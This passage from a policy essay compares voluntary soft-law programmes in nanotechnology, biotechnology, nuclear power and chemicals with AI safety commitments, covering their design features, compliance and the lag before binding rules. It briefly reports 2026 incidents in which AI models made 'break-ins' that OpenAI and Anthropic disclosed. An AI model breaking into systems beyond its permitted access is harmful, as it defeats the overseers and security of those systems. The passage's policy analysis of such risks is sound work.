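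Thierer's other examples also depend on someone with power over the participants. Insurers offer lower premiums to firms that follow the government's voluntary cybersecurity framework. Medical device makers tend to follow guidance marked "Contains Nonbinding Recommendations" to avoid attracting their regulator's attention. Thierer is more optimistic than Coglianese and Nash, but he largely agrees with them about what makes soft law effective.

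He also argues that soft law suits technical matters better than broad social values such as privacy. The AI record only partly supports him. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, one of the most technical of the 2023 promises, although they had reasons to keep their precautions secret.

### The cases compared

The table compares the programmes from earlier sections and the AI commitments on seven features. "Consequences" means a real loss for a participant that breaks its promise. "Shared fate" means one participant's failure would badly hurt the others. The table describes each programme while it was still voluntary, with two exceptions. The recombinant DNA guidelines were binding on NIH grantees from the start, and the entry for company frameworks describes them in late 2026.

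| Programme | Precise promises | Verification | Consequences | Legal backstop | Funding or purchasing condition | Few, identifiable actors | Shared fate | Participation | Compliance | Hardening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British nanomaterials reporting | Part | No | No | No | No | No | No | 13 submissions | Unknown | No |
| EPA nanomaterials programme | Part | No | No | No | No | No | No | At most 18% of those approached | Unknown | 2017, reporting only |
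| DNA synthesis screening | Yes | No | No | No | No | Part | Part | About 80% of capacity | Doubtful | 2026, for federal grantees |
| Recombinant DNA guidelines | Yes | Part | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes | About half of companies outside the condition | Two known violations in 20 years | 1976, funding condition |
| Embryo-editing statements | Part | No | No | Part | No | No | Part | No formal membership | One known violator, three children | 2021, in China |
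| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Part | Part | No | Part | No | No | Part | About 10% of firms | Unverified | Mostly, by 2002 |
| INPO | Part | Yes | Yes | Yes | Insurance | Yes | Yes | Every utility | Good by INPO's own grades | Insurance contracts |
| Self-driving safety reports | No | No | No | No | No | Part | Part | 5% to 35% | Not measurable | No, but crash reports in 2021 |
| EU disinformation code | Part | No | No | Part | No | Yes | No | Most large platforms | Inconsistent | Partly, 2025 |
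| White House pledges, 2023 | Part | No | No | No | No | Yes | Part | 16 companies | 53% publicly shown | Partly, 2025–26 |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Part | No | No | Part | No | Yes | Part | 20 companies | 60% published a framework | Partly, 2025–26 |
| Company frameworks, late 2026 | Part | Part | Part | Yes | No | Yes | Part | 12 of the 20 Seoul signatories | Largely unknown | 2026, in California |
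| White House accord, 2026 | Part | Part | No | Part | No | Yes | Part | 6 companies | First deadline 31 December | No |

The same reasons explain the entries for the number of actors and for shared fate in all four AI rows. The actors are few and easy to identify because no document has more than 20 signatories. Their fate is partly shared, since one developer's disaster could bring strict rules for all of them, but a developer can also win customers from a rival in trouble.

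The 2023 pledges specified who could have access to model weights but left "protecting children" undefined, so they were partly precise. The White House gave nobody the job of checking whether companies kept them, and a company that broke one faced no set penalty. The pledges also had no backstop, because no law was due to follow and no contract or grant depended on keeping them.

In Seoul the companies accepted a deadline for publishing a framework but kept the right to choose their own thresholds, so those promises were also partly precise. No outside body had to approve the frameworks, and companies that missed the deadline suffered only criticism. The EU's AI Act was a partial backstop, because it began to apply to general-purpose models 15 months later. The signatories again had no money at stake.

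Company frameworks contain some clear thresholds but also many hedges such as "may consider". Verification is partial. The European Commission can now demand documents and evaluate models, but no American state will require an audit until 2028. California can penalize a developer for breaking its own framework, though the maximum penalty of $1 million is a weak deterrent. The legal backstop is the strongest feature, since both California and the EU require a framework. Buyers generally do not make having one a condition of purchase.

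The 2026 accord sets dates for hiring an auditor and adopting controls, but each company writes the standards for its own controls. Verification is only partial because each company will choose and pay its own auditor. The accord has no penalties, but the government's willingness to restrict a model, as it did with one of Anthropic's in June, provides a partial backstop. No federal statute requires the companies to do what they promised, and signing is not a condition of selling to the government.

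### Features that separate the better cases from the worse

INPO and the recombinant DNA guidelines have the best records on participation and compliance. Neither record proves an effect, since INPO has no non-members for comparison and the DNA experiments may never have been dangerous. But these are the only historical cases in which participants could lose something valuable, had a regulator or legislature watching them, and depended on outside money or insurance.

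The NIH's funding condition made the guidelines binding, so it would be circular to give it much credit as a feature of soft law. Companies not subject to the condition are a better test. About half of them registered a safety committee under pressure from local laws and a possible federal law, which is some evidence that a legal backstop helps even without a funding condition.

Precise promises aren't enough to make soft law work. DNA suppliers had one of the most exact protocols in the table, but 12 of the 13 consortium members that Esvelt tested still shipped the DNA. INPO did well while deliberately avoiding checklists, but it could rely on the judgement of expert inspectors who spent weeks on each plant. Precision may still be necessary where outsiders have to judge compliance.

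Having a small number of actors is not enough for success either. The European Commission knew exactly which platforms mattered for disinformation, but those platforms applied their code inconsistently and later dropped many of their commitments. Peach Bottom's managers ignored the findings of thorough inspections for more than two years, so verification also needs someone who will act on what it finds.

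Nine historical cases are too few to show which of the other features mattered. Seven features that are each either present or absent can occur in 2⁷ = 128 combinations, and nine cases can show at most nine of them. Consequences, a legal backstop, outside money and a shared fate occur together in the two best cases, so any of them might be the main reason those cases went well. Anyone who fills in such a table also knows how each case turned out, and may be tempted to find a strong backstop where things went well.

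The large reviews cover many more programmes and offer some evidence that verification and legal threats go with success. Morgenstern and Pizer's results suggest that money mainly affects who joins. None of the reviews isolates the effect of having few actors or a shared fate, so INPO's success gives little reason to expect AI commitments to work well just because there are few developers.

The AI commitments are strongest on the design features with the least evidence behind them. They have few signatories, and the frameworks now have a legal backstop. But they have no funding or purchasing condition, their penalties are small, and their verification is mostly new or still to come.

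### How long binding rules took

| Voluntary scheme | Began | First binding rule on the same subject | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | EU duties, August 2025 | 1¼ |
| Recombinant DNA pause | July 1974 | NIH guidelines, June 1976 | 2 |
| White House AI pledges | July 2023 | EU duties, August 2025 | 2 |
| Self-driving safety reports | September 2017 | Crash reporting only, June 2021 | 4 |
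| Embryo-editing statement | December 2015 | Chinese criminal law, March 2021 | 5 |
| EU disinformation code | October 2018 | Partial recognition under the DSA, July 2025 | 7 |
| EPA nanomaterials programme | January 2008 | Reporting rule, January 2017 | 9 |
| Responsible Care in the US | Late 1980s | Gradual; three-quarters of its activities by 2002 | Over 10 |
| DNA synthesis screening | November 2009 | Condition on federal grants, November 2026 | 17 |
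| British nanomaterials reporting | September 2006 | None by 2010 | – |
| INPO | December 1979 | No statute; insurance contracts require it | – |

The years are rough because a "first binding rule" can be broad or narrow. California's law took effect five months after the EU's, and Congress restricted embryo editing in the same month as the scientists' statement.

AI has changed faster than any other field in the table, yet it had binding rules sooner than almost all of them. If technology simply outran the law, AI should have waited longest. The slow cases also do not look like a legislature failing to keep up. A federal advisory board recommended mandatory DNA screening standards in 2006, and the government chose guidance instead. When the EPA launched its voluntary programme, it already had the statute it later used for its nanomaterials rule. NHTSA also used an existing law when it ordered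 crash reports, 15 months after it had refused to require safety assessments.

Marchant has a reply to this. He told the Carnegie Council about a private meeting, about 15 years earlier, at which every federal agency said it would have to rely on soft law for nanotechnology in the short term. The agencies lacked definitions and measurement methods and expected to need ten years to develop them. That forecast was close to what happened in the United States, but France had a compulsory register by 2013. However, 90% of the register's data describing the materials were unusable, which supports the American agencies' view that they weren't ready.

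The AI statutes suggest that slow adoption may be the wrong worry, because a law passed quickly can still go out of date. California passed its law quickly, and within a year developers disclosed break-ins by their models that its definition of a critical incident does not clearly cover. Most regulatory gaps may not need new statutes, though. Gutierrez told Tech Monitor that, according to research on American law, clarifying or amending existing rules would close about 88% of the gaps that AI creates. That estimate predates the frontier commitments, and one gap that needs a new law may matter more than several that don't.

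The opposite complaint is that soft law delays binding rules. The closest thing to a test is nanomaterials, which three countries faced at about the same time. Britain and the United States tried voluntary reporting first. Britain still had no compulsory scheme in 2010, and the American rule came four years after France's register. France also differs from the other two in ways besides its choice of policy, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

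These voluntary programmes probably delayed compulsory measures, and officials' statements provide more direct evidence of this. Defra, the EPA and NHTSA each had advisers or investigators who wanted compulsory reporting or a ready backstop, but each kept to a voluntary scheme. British ministers responded to the failure of their first voluntary scheme by proposing a second.

The recombinant DNA guidelines and the AI frameworks probably sped up binding rules, because legislators and officials adopted what scientists or companies had already written. Soft law seems to delay binding rules when a government offers it as a reason not to act, and to speed them up when someone with the power to make it binding is ready to do so. The NIH had that power in 1976. In China, prosecutors and legislators acted after a scandal, and the voluntary statement had done little to speed them up or slow them down.

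### Whether the record applies to AI

There are good reasons to doubt that the record on solvents, nanotubes and reactors applies to AI, the most basic being that the pollution studies measure averages. If most factories cut their emissions by 5%, people breathe slightly cleaner air even if one factory does nothing. But one careless AI developer can release a model that helps someone make a weapon, even if most other developers have become slightly safer. DNA synthesis and embryo editing are closer comparisons, because in both a single failure could do the harm that everyone else was trying to prevent.

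Those cases are not encouraging, but AI has far fewer important actors than either. Dawson and Segerson (2003) describe why this might matter. When a government threatens a whole industry with regulation, a firm can do nothing and hope that the others do enough to prevent it. In a group of five, one firm's refusal is more likely to lead to regulation for all five, so each has a stronger reason to contribute. Outsiders can also keep track of five firms more easily than 500.

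The size of the relevant group of developers depends on the danger. Only a handful of companies can train the most capable model in a given year. More can train one that matches it a year or two later, and some of them, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, publish their weights and did not sign the Seoul commitments. The INPO comparison is therefore reasonable for harms that only the newest models can cause, but developers look more like the 200 DNA suppliers when last year's models can cause the harm too.

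The comparison with INPO is weaker still because nuclear utilities competed little, while AI developers compete for the same customers and staff. Several developers have said in writing that they may relax their safeguards if a rival does. They can still accept a setback, as Anthropic and OpenAI did when they paused work in 2026. Chemical companies were rivals too, and Responsible Care may have reduced accidents where safety saved them money. AI companies will probably keep promises that save them money, such as protecting their model weights from theft, more readily than promises that delay a product.

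Rapid change can help or hinder voluntary commitments. Morgenstern and Pizer expected voluntary programmes to achieve more in new areas, where firms have not yet made the cheap improvements, and much of AI safety is new. A flexible code can also be revised as evidence comes in, but this helps only if the reasons for revising it are good. Biologists relaxed the recombinant DNA guidelines after tests had reassured them, whereas AI companies loosened their promises to pause largely because of what competitors might do, even as their models were becoming more capable.

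Governments might be able to supply the missing condition by refusing to buy from developers that break their promises. Gutierrez argues in *Procurement as an AI Governance Change Agent* (The Regulatory Review, 2022) that soft law standards can promote responsible procurement of AI. A purchasing rule could cover all of a developer's models, much as the NIH's condition covered all the recombinant DNA work at an institution.

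An AI developer has more alternatives than a university biologist did in 1976, however, because private customers and investors can replace the government's money. Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract rather than accept terms it objected to. The dispute also shows that a government may use its buying power to pursue whatever it wants, including fewer restrictions on a model.

The last and most serious difference is that nobody could rely on learning from a large enough AI disaster. Chemical companies and nuclear utilities founded their programmes after a disaster had shown them what could go wrong, and then had decades to improve. The RSPB advises against voluntary schemes for serious risks that are irreversible or poorly understood, and some AI risks may be both. On this view, the historical record overstates how well soft law would work for AI, because it comes entirely from technologies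 whose failures people survived and studied.

However, AI has already produced smaller failures to learn from. The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026 led to European inquiries and shaped the White House accord within about three months. INPO also used minor incidents at one plant to warn the others. Other people can learn a lot from near misses, but only if they hear about them, and they heard about the break-ins because the two companies chose to disclose them.
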